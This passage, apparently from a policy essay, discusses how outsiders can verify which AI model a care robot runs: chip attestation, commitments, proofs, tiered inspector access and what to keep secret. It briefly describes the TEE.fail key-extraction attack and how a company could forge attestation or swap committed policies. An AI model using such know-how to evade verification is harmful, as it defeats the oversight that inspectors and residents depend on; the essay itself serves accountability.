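A faster alternative is to have a chip certify which software it has loaded. The manufacturer installs a secret key in the chip. The chip calculates a hash of the loaded program or model and uses the key to sign a statement containing the hash, and an inspector checks the signature with the manufacturer. The chip can also run the model in a protected area that the computer's owner is not supposed to be able to read or change. In 2024, Jianwei Zhu and colleagues found that this protection slowed Nvidia's H100 chip by less than 7% for most typical requests to a language model.

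Attestation is practical for large models, whereas full zero-knowledge proofs mostly are not. But it depends on trusting the chip's manufacturer and the chip's resistance to tampering, rather than on mathematical assumptions. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix described TEE.fail, an attack that extracts the secret keys from current server processors with equipment costing less than $1,000. With these keys, an attacker can forge statements about what software a computer is running.

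The attack requires physical access to the computer. This protects a nursing home from remote hackers, but the company under inspection usually has that access to its own machines. An inspector can reasonably use attestation to catch mistakes and casual cheating, but should add surprise visits or occasional full proofs when the company has a strong motive to deceive.

### What the December 2026 announcement means for these methods

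These methods depend on certain calculations being practically impossible. If a maker could construct two policies with the same fingerprint, it could commit to one and later swap in the other. Many short zero-knowledge proofs, including Google's, rely on elliptic-curve cryptography, so someone who broke it could forge proofs of false statements.

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that each company, while testing models it had not released, had discovered flaws in some of the cryptographic methods that keep internet traffic secure. Because the flaws are mathematical, a simple software update can't repair them. The companies did not name the algorithms. They said there was no immediate threat to the public and that the findings do not affect the newer standards of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which are meant to withstand quantum computers.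 Both companies plan to move their own systems to these standards in the first half of 2027.

The announcement doesn't imply that commitments have stopped working. One of the NIST standards, SLH-DSA, relies entirely on hash functions such as SHA-256, so the companies' assurance about the standards is also reassuring for commitments that use such functions. It is less reassuring for proofs that use elliptic curves. thezvi's *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* lists a 3 December announcement by Google and Mozilla that they would move away from P-256, a widely used elliptic curve. This only hints at where the weaknesses lie. Large quantum computers would break elliptic curves anyway, so a maker designing a proof system now should choose one based on hashes.

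If the signatures that protect the robot's software updates from attackers use one of the older methods, replacing them is the maker's most urgent task. Replacing a commitment is less urgent, because the maker can commit to the same policy again with a newer method before the old one fails.

Secrets are harder to protect once commitments to them are published, since nobody can recall a commitment that others have copied. This matters if the secrets include facts about a resident's health. *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws*, a proposal for auditing governments whose rules are themselves secret, addresses the problem with a form of privacy that doesn't depend on any calculation being difficult. A later breakthrough might let someone forge a proof, but it would not reveal what the old records contained. The paper also describes how to prevent officials from back-dating records.

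### Access by degrees

A proof can't settle some questions, such as whether a secret policy is any good. To answer them, someone has to see the policy, but it doesn't have to be made public.

Regulators and courts are the obvious choice to check an unpublished system. Under the protocol, they can open the commitments confidentially, much as the EU's highest court wants authorities to examine disputed trade secrets. Article 74 of the EU's AI Act will also let authorities demand a high-risk system's source code, but only if they need it to judge compliance and other checks have proved insufficient. This restriction fits Kroll and colleagues' view that code often reveals little. For a trained system, an authority would usually learn more from running its own tests than from reading the code.

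Outside testers can work with less access, for instance by sending requests to a model and studying its answers. Kroll and colleagues consider this the weakest way to examine software, because a tester who sees only inputs and outputs can't easily find the cause of a failure. A tester who also sees the internal parts can find it more easily. In the curtain robot, such a tester would see that the program treats missing information about clothing as "undressed" and therefore covers the camera.

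Evaluators can also work inside a company. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a law that would require embedded evaluators, risk assessments and outside testing at the leading AI companies. In *AI #197*, thezvi reports that OpenAI has announced it will allow at least some form of embedded evaluators. Unlike outside testers, who see the model the company gives them, an embedded evaluator can see unreleased models and notice if staff ignore a worrying result. But the evaluator may come to identify with colleagues or hope for a job at the company, so the company should not choose or pay its own evaluators.

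Access can also depend on time. Trail of Bits considers it good practice to wait 30 days after a fix becomes available before publishing full details of a fault. This is reasonable for software that updates itself, but nursing homes that install updates less often would need longer.

Anthropic used a mix of these methods in November 2026 for four papers on lattices, the mathematics behind some of the NIST standards. The US government and outside cryptographers saw drafts before publication. The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026) reports that the main result, a new method for quantum computers, is much slower than existing methods at the key sizes people use. An independent group of cryptographers recommended continuing the move to the new standards.

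The secrecy allowed rumours to spread before publication, and Kobeissi asked why people like him had been left to reassure cryptocurrency owners. Anthropic could have prevented much of the alarm without revealing the method if it had announced earlier which systems were safe.

### Trusting the inspector

Confidential inspection requires the public to trust the inspector. An inspector may be incompetent, too friendly with the company or under political pressure, and residents can't check the work because they can't see what the inspector saw. After the announcement of 5 December, nearly everyone had to rely on the companies' own account of their findings.

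Commitments reduce how much people have to take on trust. In many American jurisdictions, voting machines must run certified software, but Kroll and colleagues note that polling places have often used uncertified updates. With a public commitment to the certified version and a proof for each decision, anyone could detect uncertified software. The public would still have to trust the inspector's judgement that the policy was acceptable, but not the company's promise to use it.

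Having more than one inspector also helps, especially if the people affected choose one of them. Residents' families could appoint an expert who sees everything the regulator sees and is allowed to publish a dissenting opinion. The Record reported in December 2026 that Britain's cybersecurity agency had confirmed that the new cryptographic discovery was genuine. That is some reassurance, but the confirmation was not fully independent because the agency had learned of the discovery from the US government.

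Inspectors can also publish a good deal without giving away secrets. The cryptographers who reviewed Anthropic's lattice papers asked AI companies to report what they had tried to break, which systems they had failed to break and how much effort they had put into each. An inspector of care robots could do the same and say which parts of the system the maker had refused to show. The maker can also agree to open its commitments after a fixed period or once it has withdrawn a model from use. Inspectors have good reason to be careful if they know that outsiders will see the same evidence in five years.

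Publishing everything would not remove the need for trust either, since most residents would have to rely on someone else to read the code. But they could choose that person, and anyone who disagreed could look for themselves. That is a real advantage, so secrecy should need a specific reason, such as protecting a resident's privacy or preventing a particular attack. For the curtain robot, a sensible division might look like this:

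| Sense | Public | Confidential, for inspectors and courts | Secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traceability | The norms, their order of priority, who chose them and when they changed | Links to the code of the distress detector; records of training data; minutes that name residents | The key that signs updates |
| Verifiability | The curtain rule's code and proof; the program that checks proofs; test results | The exact threshold for distress; faults that homes have not yet repaired; access to the trained models | Questions for future tests, until the tests are over |
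| Non-deception | That it is a robot, what it can sense and what it records | Research on what individual residents believe about it | No sensor, recording or commercial motive |
| Intelligibility | How the robot decides in general, with examples | The reasons for a particular decision, which the resident may also see; a language model's full written reasoning | Other residents' data, when the robot explains a decision to someone |
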